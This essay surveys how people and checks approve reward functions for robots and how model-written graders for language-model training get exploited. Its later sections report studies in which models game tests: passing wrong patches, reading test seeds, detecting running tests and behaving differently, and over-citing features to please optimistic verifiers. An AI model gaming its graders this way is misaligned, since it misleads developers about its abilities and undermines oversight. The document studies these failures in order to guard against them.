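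In Text2Reward, the user sees a video of the trained policy and its learning curve but no code. Xie and colleagues gave the feedback in their experiments themselves. When a robot arm had to stack one cube on another, two rounds of comments raised the success rate from zero to almost 100% if GPT-4's first draft was fairly good, but helped less if it was poor. A four-legged robot that was supposed to lie down lay the wrong way up, and one sentence of feedback corrected it. Xie and colleagues also imagine a robot that opens a cabinet by pulling the edge of the door, which could damage the furniture and the robot. A user who saw this could say "use the door handles".

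*REvolve* (Hazra, Sygkounas and colleagues, 2025) gave people more influence. GPT-4 Turbo writes 16 reward functions per generation, and a policy is trained on each in a simulator. Ten evaluators each watch 20 pairs of videos, choose the better video in each pair or declare a tie, and tick boxes for what they liked and what needs improvement. The Elo system, used to rate chess players, turns their choices into a score for each reward. A new reward stays in the population if its score is at least the average of the group it joins. GPT-4 Turbo receives the evaluators' comments when it modifies or combines the remaining rewards.

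A new group of evaluators compared the best policies. In simulated driving, a human driver scored 1586, REvolve's policy 1575, a policy from Eureka with human feedback 1499, and one trained on an expert's reward 1397. These scores are relative, so a policy that scores close to a human driver may still be unsafe. Hazra and colleagues also trained new policies on REvolve's reward in heavier traffic. These policies drove for an average of 135 steps out of a possible 1,000, while the human driver completed all 1,000. Hazra and colleagues suspect that the policy sometimes failed to detect oncoming cars, so the reward may not be the cause.

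If all 16 carts in a generation drove through the aisle, REvolve's evaluators would still rank them, and its rule would still keep the better ones. An approver would need the option to reject every candidate, and the old reward would have to stay in place until someone approved a new one. The search would also have to stop using rejected rewards as parents, or the same fault could recur in the next generation.

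### What the approver sees

The simplest thing to show an approver is the change in the code:

```diff
 if contact:
-    reward -= 20
+    reward -= 5
```

The approver can see that the penalty is now a quarter of what it was, but not that the cart will take a different route. A large penalty also doesn't always have a large effect. An example program in the REvolve paper subtracts 100 for a collision, which is labeled a high penalty in a code comment. But a later line limits the total reward at each step to between −1 and 1, so a collision can lower a step's reward by at most 2. GPT-4 made this program by combining two others, one of which subtracted only 1. An approver who saw only the change from 1 to 100 would think the penalty had become a hundred times stronger.

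Videos show behaviour directly, but they can easily miss a rare accident. If the cart hits someone on 5% of short trips, there is a 60% chance that ten randomly chosen videos contain no contact. Choosing the situations deliberately would help. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) presents a method that picks situations likely to help a designer correct a reward. In one example, the self-driving car crashed on a road with only two other vehicles. A simple measure of difficulty had rated some of the most useful situations as easy, so an engineer who showed only the busiest roads would have missed them. The method worked better than choosing situations at random or by difficulty, but the experiments used simulated designers, and a real person might overlook what a situation reveals.

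An approver could instead see a list of what the change gains and costs. For the cart, it might look like this:

| Per 1,000 trips | Penalty of 20 | Penalty of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Route | Outside | Through the aisle |
| Driving time | 267 minutes | 167 minutes |
| Contacts with people | 0 | 50 |

The new reward saves 100 minutes and causes 50 contacts, or one contact for every two minutes saved. A warehouse manager can refuse that trade without ever having seen a reward function. But the list is only as accurate as the tests behind it. If the engineer counted 50 contacts in 1,000 simulated trips, the simulator's true rate probably lies between 38 and 65 per 1,000, and the rate in the real warehouse could fall outside that range.

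Su and colleagues suggest that stakeholders could review and approve objectives in plain language. But "Deliver boxes quickly and avoid people" describes the cart's reward whether the penalty is 20 or 5, so approving that sentence would not determine which penalty is used to train the cart.

### How well people judge rewards

Even specialists often misjudge what a reward will do. For *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues asked 30 people with training or research experience in reinforcement learning to write a reward for a small grid game. The agent must avoid hunger for as many steps as possible, but it can eat only when it is not thirsty, and the food and water are in different corners. The reward has only four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst.

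In this simple game, 53% of the participants submitted a reward whose best policy was wrong in at least one layout. When the food and water were in adjacent corners, 83% of the rewards were valid, compared with 47% when the food and water were in opposite corners. An approver who watched the agent only in an easy layout could therefore approve a reward that fails in a harder one.

The most common cause was that participants judged each state separately. Most of them (83%) reasoned along the lines of "this state is best, so it gets the highest number", while only 30% mentioned that rewards add up over time. One participant chose these values:

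| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −1 | 0.3 |
| Not hungry | −0.35 | 1 |

The reward gives the best state the highest value and the worst state the lowest, but the best policy under it is to stay at the water, repeatedly collecting 0.3 for drinking, and never eat. Someone who approves a reward by checking that each line rewards something good or penalises something bad can make the same mistake.

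Booth and colleagues also found that a reward can work with one training algorithm and fail with another. With the reward values −0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 1, an agent trained with one algorithm spent about 232,000 steps without hunger over all of training, while an agent trained with another spent only 107. Changing the discount factor also changed the ranking of rewards. An approval should therefore cover the training settings as well as the code, and a new algorithm or discount factor should require a new approval.

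People choose between rewards more accurately when they can see how each one ranks behaviour. In *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, 11 practitioners repeatedly chose between two rewards for the same grid game. When they saw only the rewards, they picked the one that trained better agents 65% of the time, and more than half of them did no better than chance. Six participants spent longer on this rewards-only version of the task than on the others and still did worse.

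The researchers then added a score for how well each reward agreed with an expert's ranking of 12 recorded runs. With the score, participants chose correctly 93% of the time, and with a chart of the rankings as well, 95%. If there are no ties, the score is

(pairs ranked the same way − pairs ranked the opposite way) / all pairs

It is 1 for complete agreement and −1 for complete disagreement.

A reward function can score highly despite a dangerous mismatch with human judgment. In the paper's driving example, the reward's ranking of four options matches a person's on five of the six pairs, so the score is (5 − 1)/6, about 0.67. The rankings differ on whether a car should stay parked or accept a 10% chance of crashing. With 12 runs there are 66 pairs, so a single disagreement of this kind would leave the score at 0.97, which many approvers would probably accept. Approvers should see the disputed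 pairs as well as the score.

The study also doesn't show what people do when the score is wrong. The "expert" ranking came from the game's own measure of success, so the participants had good reason to trust it. If the ranking had left out a hazard, participants who trusted it could have chosen the worse reward.

Rani, Booth and Sreedharan (2025) report a more hopeful result in *Goals vs. Rewards*. They showed 15 people, most of whom had never taken a course in AI, a table of rewards for a simple task, such as a robot moving a suitcase. The participants chose which of three videos showed the behaviour the rewards would produce, and they were right 91% of the time. A separate group of 15 wrote the rewards themselves, and 53% of their answers were wrong. Reading a reward therefore seems easier than writing one, at least when there are only a few behaviours to choose from.

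Rani and colleagues also designed the tasks so that no outcome depended on chance, and they warn that their results may not apply to larger or less predictable settings. The cart's faulty penalty is dangerous because contact is uncertain. A participant who saw only one trip through the aisle, without contact, would have no reason to object to the penalty.

Eureka improved on human-written rewards even when these were far from the best possible, which led Ma and colleagues to suggest that designers know which variables matter but are less skilled at turning them into a reward. If so, an approver is more likely to notice that a reward leaves out forklifts than that a penalty should be 12 instead of 5. None of these studies tested whether people would refuse a dangerous reward, so they don't directly show how often an approver would miss one.

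### Which changes a person should read

Suppose that a system proposes 1,000 reward changes, of which 20 are dangerous. A reward critic catches 80% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 10% of the rest:

- dangerous changes flagged: 0.80 × 20 = 16
- safe changes flagged: 0.10 × 980 = 98
- dangerous changes passed: 20 − 16 = 4

The critic flags 114 changes, and about six in seven of those are false alarms. A person who read only these 114 would save a lot of work but would never see the four dangerous changes that the critic passes.

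Compare this with two other arrangements, and assume that the person also catches 80% of dangerous changes.

| Arrangement | Changes the person reads | Dangerous changes that go into training |
|---|---|---|
| Reject every flagged change | 0 | 4 |
| Let the person release flagged changes | 114 | 4 to about 7 |
| Reject every flagged change and have the person read the rest | 886 | About 1 to 4 |

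The ranges depend on whether the person and the critic make the same mistakes. If their errors are independent, the person misses 20% of the dangerous changes they read. In the second arrangement, the person then releases about three of the 16 changes that the critic caught, so about seven get through in total. In the third, about one of the four changes that the critic missed gets through. If the person overlooks exactly the same changes as the critic, four get through in both arrangements.

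A person who reviews only flagged changes can approve safe ones that the critic flagged by mistake, but this can't make the system safer than rejecting every flagged change. To catch unsafe changes that the critic missed, someone also has to review changes it passed.

The person's errors are unlikely to be fully independent of the critic's. Two language models often make the same mistakes, and a person who reads the same incomplete task description as the critic may overlook the same hazard. The person may also read a change less carefully after the critic has labeled it "safe". Asking the person to record a decision before seeing the critic's verdict would remove that influence, but both would still rely on the same incomplete description.

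Nobody is likely to read 886 changes carefully when only four are dangerous. Checking a random tenth of them would mean reading about 89 changes, with only a 34% chance of including any of the four. Such a check is mainly useful for estimating how often the critic is wrong.

If the engineer instead sent the person only the changes to lines that mention people or contact, the person would miss changes elsewhere that can weaken a penalty just as much. Suppose the cart's contact penalty stays at 20 and the charge for each second rises from 0.1 to 0.3. The aisle now saves 1.8 per trip instead of 0.6, so the penalty has to exceed 1.8 / 0.05 = 36 to keep the cart out. The cart would start using the aisle even though the contact line had not changed.

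It would be better to decide which changes need human approval by looking at their results. If a policy trained on the new reward has more contacts or more near misses than one trained on the approved reward, the change needs human approval, regardless of the critic's output.

### When rewards change faster than people can read

Su and colleagues want language models to adjust rewards as agents learn. They see the days or weeks a person takes to diagnose and repair a reward as a weakness of the old method, but human approval brings back some of that delay. They don't discuss this conflict, though they warn that frequent reward changes may make learning unstable.

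In some systems, a person has enough time to review every reward change. Training one generation of REvolve's driving policies took about 50 hours on 16 GPUs, and one person could read 16 reward functions in that time. But if a faster system proposed 200 changes a day and each took ten minutes to review, one person could review only 48 in eight hours, leaving 152 waiting. If the system uses a change whenever nobody has objected in time, most changes go into training unread. If it keeps the old reward until somebody approves the new one, the delay only slows progress, unless the old reward is dangerous. In that case, someone should stop the machine while they review the replacement.

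Not every reward change needs its own approval. A faulty reward in a simulator hurts nobody, so a team could let the search run freely there and require approval only before a policy controls a real machine. For a machine that keeps learning while in use, the team could approve limits in advance, such as a minimum contact penalty and a maximum number of contacts in testing. The system could make changes within those limits by itself, but a person would have to approve any others.

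The comparison also has to be with the last version that a person approved in full. If each change lowers the contact penalty by 5%, no single step looks serious. But after ten steps, a penalty of 20 has become

20 × 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 11.97

which is below the threshold of 12, and the cart goes into the aisle. An approver who sees only the latest step would compare 12.6 with 11.97.

### The legal duty of human oversight

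Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while the systems are in use. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand what it can and cannot do, remain aware of automation bias (the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output), disregard or override the system's output, and stop it. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment, in force since 27 July, had moved the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law.

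The cart would count as high-risk under the EU AI Act only if it met certain conditions, for instance if its software served as a safety component. Separate EU safety rules also apply to machines. Even if the cart were high-risk, Article 14 would not obviously require anyone to approve a reward that changes only during training in a simulator, because the article concerns systems in use and does not mention reward functions. It would be more relevant to a cart that rewrites its reward while working among people, because the person in charge would have to understand the cart's behaviour well enough to know when to stop it.

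## Checking the graders that models write for training language models

Developers also train language models by reinforcement learning, and a faulty reward can teach them the wrong behaviour too. The language model takes the place of the cart's policy, a prompt sets the task, and the model's answer is the behaviour that earns the reward. The reward comes from a grader, which may be a test suite that runs the model's code, a rubric that another model applies, or a program that compares the answer with a known correct answer.

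Language models now write many of these graders or do the grading themselves. A survey, *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), gives several examples. A method called RLCF extracts a checklist from each instruction, and an AI judge or a specialised program grades the response on each item. In ZeroGUI, a vision-language model estimates from screenshots whether an agent has completed its task on a computer, a check that previously required a handwritten script.

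### A test that accepts a wrong program

Suppose a developer is training a language model to write software for the warehouse cart. One prompt asks for a function that sends the cart through the aisle only if nobody is there. Another model has written two tests for it:

```python
assert choose_route(people_in_aisle=0) == "short"
assert choose_route(people_in_aisle=3) == "long"
```

The model in training answers with this program:

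```python
def choose_route(people_in_aisle):
    return "long" if people_in_aisle > 1 else "short"
```

The program passes both tests, but it sends the cart into the aisle whenever exactly one person is there.

A common training method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), has the model answer each prompt several times and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. Suppose three of eight answers are correct, two contain this mistake but still pass, and three fail a test. A pass earns 1 and a failure 0, so the average is 5/8 = 0.625. All five passing answers are 0.375 above the average, so training reinforces the two wrong programs as strongly as the three correct ones. If no answer is correct and two pass with the mistake, the average is 0.25, and training reinforces only those two wrong programs.

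A failed test is good evidence that an answer is wrong, but a pass only means that the tests found none of the faults they cover, as *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) points out. An AI judge that searches for errors can also reject valid answers.

Rubrics can give a hazard too little weight, just as reward functions can. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes a common form, in which each criterion has a positive or negative weight and a judge decides whether the answer meets it:

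reward = (sum of the weights of all criteria met) / (sum of the positive weights)

Suppose a rubric for delivery instructions gives 6 points for the fastest route and 4 for clear steps, and subtracts 2 for sending the cart through an occupied aisle. If the fastest route goes through that aisle, clear instructions for it score (6 + 4 − 2)/10 = 0.8, while clear instructions for a slower, safe route score 4/10 = 0.4. The penalty would have to exceed 6 points for the safe route to score higher.

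### Wrong fixes that pass real tests

*Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) measured how often test suites accept wrong programs. The main sample was 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a public set of software bugs with tests. A language model tried to write patches (changes to the code) that would pass the tests without fixing the bug. Rajan ran the passing patches alongside the correct fix and counted a task only if at least one patch behaved differently from the fix.

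Claude Sonnet 4 found such a patch for 22.4% of the tasks, and the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 for 57.8%, so the result depends on the attacker as well as the tests. Both models had seen part of the correct fix, which a model in training would not see. Without it, Sonnet 5.5's rate was 32.0%. Some of the patches may be acceptable alternatives to the correct fix. If only differences on inputs mentioned in the bug report count, the first two rates fall to 8.2% and 21.8%.

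Wrong fixes have also entered training data. The developers of the coding model SWE-agent-LM-32B trained it on 5,016 recorded attempts, which they kept because the patches passed the tests. Rajan ran 873 of these patches. On cases described in the bug report, 19.4% gave a different answer from the correct fix. Claude Opus 5.5 judged 6.9% of the 873 to be wrong fixes, and a second model's review suggested that this figure could be as high as 10.5%, but no person checked any of them.

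One wrong fix detected the tests' random seeds and returned answers from a prewritten table. Another removed the HTTPS and signature checks from a service that issues access tokens. Both passed the tests, although the second made the software less secure.

### Training on leaky tests

Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, tested how such gaps affect a model during training, with the main analyses fixed in advance. Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct, a small coding model, on 250 short Python exercises from the public set MBPP. Zhang rewarded one version using MBPP's original tests, about three per exercise, and the other using about 105 automatically generated tests per exercise instead. Everything else was the same, and Zhang repeated each version with five random seeds. The experiment compares weak tests with thorough ones, so it doesn't show whether tests written by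 language models are worse than those written by people.

Zhang counted a false acceptance whenever a program passed the original tests, and so earned the reward, but failed the extra ones. About 15% of the rewarded programs were false acceptances. The extra tests contain mistakes too, so Zhang reviewed all 2,821 cases under written rules. About 48% of these programs were actually wrong (95% interval: 36% to 61%), so roughly 7% of all rewarded programs were wrong.

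The leaky tests had a small effect on the finished model. On 292 exercises that neither version had trained on, scored with the extra tests, the model trained on the leaky tests was 0.20 percentage points behind, with a 95% upper confidence limit of 0.75 points. During training, however, the leaky tests gave rewards 8.37 points higher, so a developer who watched only the reward would have overestimated the model.

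False acceptances did not become more common during training, even in runs twice as long with two other small models, although the test on one of those models could have missed a moderate rise. On most exercises with persistent errors, the untrained models already made the same mistakes. Zhang concludes that training probably selected errors the models already made rather than teaching them to exploit the tests. In 11.9% of the groups where any answer passed, every passing answer was a false acceptance, as in the second cart example.

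These results apply to models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on short exercises. A more capable model may find loopholes that a small one never tries.

*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* argues that training language models is robust to erroneous rewards. This is less reassuring when the errors are systematic. Random errors tend to average out over many attempts, but a gap in a test suite rewards the same wrong program every time.

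### A habit that pays on every task

Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, found clearer harm. They trained a language model with 4 billion parameters to explain why a set of access rules had allowed or blocked an action by a software agent. Each decision depends on up to ten features, such as the user's role. There are only 124,416 combinations of feature values, so a program can work out exactly which features decided each case. The program can therefore give every explanation a true score, which falls if the explanation leaves out a deciding feature or cites an irrelevant one.

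The researchers built seven kinds of faulty grader themselves, one of which used a language model as a judge. Before training, they measured each grader's selection error, which is how often it scores the worse of two explanations higher, with ties counting as half. They then trained the model on each grader for 150 steps and tracked its true score, which started at 0.731. Where the table gives two scores, they come from two random seeds.

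| What the grader rewards | Selection error | True score after training |
|---|---|---|
| The true score | 0 | 0.838 and 0.905 |
| The right decision, whatever the reasons | 0.504 | 0.714 |
| Features that are enough to settle the decision | 0.208 | 0.667 and 0.639 |
| Including the deciding features | 0.132 | 0.692 |
| The true score, with 15% of features misread at random | 0.143 | 0.678 and 0.648 |
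| The true score, with an AI judge reading the explanation | 0.090 | 0.865 |

The third grader has a loophole, because citing nearly every feature is always enough to settle the decision. During training, the number of cited features rose from between five and six to about eight. On new cases, the first of the two trained models scored 0.940 with this grader but 0.667 on the true measure. The fourth grader has much the same loophole, as would a rubric that gives points for correct statements and subtracts nothing for false ones. The model learned almost nothing from the second grader, because nearly every answer contained the right decision and so all the answers in a group earned the same reward at 137 of 150 steps.

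The AI judge did no measurable harm, but it only identified which features an explanation cited, and ordinary code calculated the score. The result also comes from a single training run.

Arunkumar and colleagues call a grader optimistic if it scores explanations above their true value on average. They fitted the loss in true score with

loss ≈ β × s × u

where s is the selection error and u is the share of training steps at which the answers in a group earn different rewards. The constant β was 1.81 for optimistic graders and 0.77 for pessimistic ones. With s at 0.2 and u at 0.6, the formula predicts a loss of 0.22 for an optimistic grader and 0.09 for a pessimistic one. In a second implementation, the constants fell to 0.57 and 0.18, so the formula is better for ranking graders than for predicting the size of the damage.

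This result probably differs from Zhang's because the graders rewarded different things. Zhang's wrong programs had little in common, and on the exercise with the most persistent errors, all 55 truly wrong programs were different. Citing every feature raises the reward on every task, so training can reinforce this one habit across the whole set.

A learned habit may also spread to other behaviour. Rajan cites a November 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, which found that reward hacking learned in production coding environments generalised to broader misalignment. The model also behaved in ways its developers did not want outside the tasks where it had learned to cheat. Zhang adds that this effect comes from cheating, which is absent when a weak test accepts an ordinary mistake. The finding is therefore a reason to worry more about a model that learns to recognise its tests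 than about one that mistakenly writes `> 1` instead of `> 0`.

### Running right and wrong answers through the grader

A developer can find many gaps in a grader by giving it answers that are known to be wrong. For the route function, the correct condition is `people_in_aisle > 0`. The developer could replace the 0 with 1, 2 or 3, and also write one program that always returns "short" and another that always returns "long". The two tests reject three of these five wrong programs but accept the versions with `> 1` and `> 2`. A third test, with one person in the aisle, would reject both.

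The grader also has to accept correct answers, because otherwise training would penalise correct programs. Model-written tests often fail this requirement. Rajan had Claude Sonnet 4 write new tests to block wrong patches, and 65 of 105 (61.9%) rejected the correct fix. Among the failures he examined more closely, the causes included a wrong import path and a check that reversed what the function was supposed to do.

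Running a new test is a better way to check that it works than asking a model. Rajan's AI judge classified 92 tests as blocking the wrong patch. He could check 61 of these verdicts by running the code, and only 31 of them were right. In one set of repairs, the judge marked seven of eight tasks as fixed, but running the tests confirmed only one. Rajan later required every new test to pass on the correct fix and fail on the wrong one, and obtained working tests for 290 of 324 wrong fixes.

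When the answer is a table or a set of measurements, a developer can test the grader by corrupting a correct output. Rajan scaled values, shuffled rows and replaced numbers with missing values, which gave 780 wrong outputs for 40 scientific tasks. Five of the graders accepted a clearly wrong output. One gave full reward to a table with every location missing, because it checked only the number of rows and the lowest value.

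A grader can pass all of these checks and still have gaps. SWE-bench Pro V2 is a set of coding tasks whose maintainers had spent 404 engineer-hours repairing or removing faulty tasks. Claude Sonnet 5.5 still found wrong patches that passed the tests on 23 of 100 sampled tasks. In one such patch, a security option rejected only the two arguments that the tests used.

A developer can also find tests that accept wrong answers before training by sampling answers from the untrained model. Zhang sampled 16 answers per exercise and, among those that passed the original tests, calculated the share that failed the extra tests. This share predicted fairly well where false acceptances would appear in training, with a rank correlation of 0.80. About half of the false acceptances came from 18 of the 250 exercises. But the method requires a second, more thorough set of tests, and if the same model wrote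 both sets, they could have the same gaps.

### Exact rules in code, judgement in a model

Some graders combine fixed rules with an AI judge. In *Joint Optimization of Tool Creation and Use for Large Language Model Agents*, Tam, Lin and colleagues (2026) used such a grader to train a model that writes small software tools. Each tool consists of a Python function and a description that other models use to call it. To grade each tool, a program checked that the names in the two parts matched, an evaluator model tried the tool on test questions, and an AI judge rated its quality.

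An early training run went wrong after five steps. The share of tools whose description named a function missing from the code had fallen to zero, but it rose to 13.5% at the next step and 14.1% at the one after. The program gave such a tool nothing, while the judge only halved its score. If the judge gave 0.4 and its score had a weight of 0.5, the broken tool would earn

0 + 0 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2

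Tam and colleagues concluded from this failure that code should enforce any rule it can check exactly, the judge's prompt should state the same rules, and the judge's score should count only if the answer passes the code's checks. They also recommend tracking how often answers break each rule, because the total reward was still rising just before the failure.

Their explanation of the failure is not entirely consistent. They say the judge's partial credit rewarded broken tools, but also that the system stopped those attempts before the judge saw them. If the system stopped them first, the judge could only have encouraged the style of code that led to the mistake. The principle is still sensible, because a judge that gives partial credit for a fatal error can raise the reward of a broken answer. For the cart's software, "never enter an occupied aisle" should be a test that sets the whole reward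 to zero if the program fails it. The judge could then rate how readable the code is.

A strong model's mistakes may be harder for a judge to recognise, which is another reason to rely on code. In a separate exploratory experiment, Zhang asked judges to tell false acceptances from correct programs without running them. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored about 0.9 (0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect) on programs from the small trained models, but only 0.62 on its own. Another strong model did no better on those programs, so the low score does not show that DeepSeek-V4-Pro was favouring its own work.

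### Held-out tests and reviews by laboratories

To find out whether training improved the model, developers need tasks it has not trained on and tests they did not use to reward it. New tasks alone are not enough, because if every test suite for the cart's software leaves out one person in the aisle, a program with `> 1` will pass on new tasks too. Someone who knows what the software is for could write the held-out tests, or at least the ones that cover people and other hazards.

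OpenAI published guidelines for reinforcement learning on 29 September 2026, after its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI recommends that AI agents and people review the training data, and that developers adjust graders to penalise attempts to exploit the test environment. It also recommends that developers track whether a model recognises that it is being tested, and set thresholds for blocking.

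The guidelines also say that automated graders should not see the model's step-by-step reasoning. If a grader penalised reasoning that mentioned cheating, the model could learn to cheat without mentioning it, just as the cart could avoid a penalty by pointing its camera away from people. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) similarly says that a model is easier to monitor if its reasoning states an intention to cheat. It also says that OpenAI now requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training, and a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and then to public release.

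These are OpenAI's own descriptions of its practice, and outsiders have only begun to examine it. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi reports that OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors on 16 November. One of them, Apollo Research, will examine the claim that training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions. Apollo will have access to relevant training data and plans to publish a report on training incentives. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable.

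### Where the parallel with robots fails

A grader for code is in some ways easier to check than a robot's reward. A developer can run a program directly, without modeling friction or how people move, and can test a wrong program in seconds. Finding out what a faulty robot reward does usually requires training a policy on it first. Essays and advice have no simulator, so the developer can compare one judge's verdict with another's or ask a person, but cannot run a simulation to see what harm the text would cause.

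The other difference is that a language model may be able to reason about its grader. The cart discovers by trial and error that rolling back and forth earns reward, whereas a language model may read the tests or guess what they contain. One of the patches in Rajan's audit checked whether two test functions were running and behaved differently if they were. Hiding the tests helps somewhat. On Terminal-Bench 4.1, another set of computer tasks, Claude Sonnet 5.5 found a way to cheat on 2 of 62 tasks when it could read the grader, and on none when it couldn't.

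A model that recognises a test may also behave well only while the test lasts. The cart can behave differently in a test only if the test looks different from ordinary work. A language model can notice much subtler signs, such as a file name or an unusually tidy task. A good result on held-out tests is therefore weaker evidence of how the model ordinarily behaves if it could tell that they were tests.
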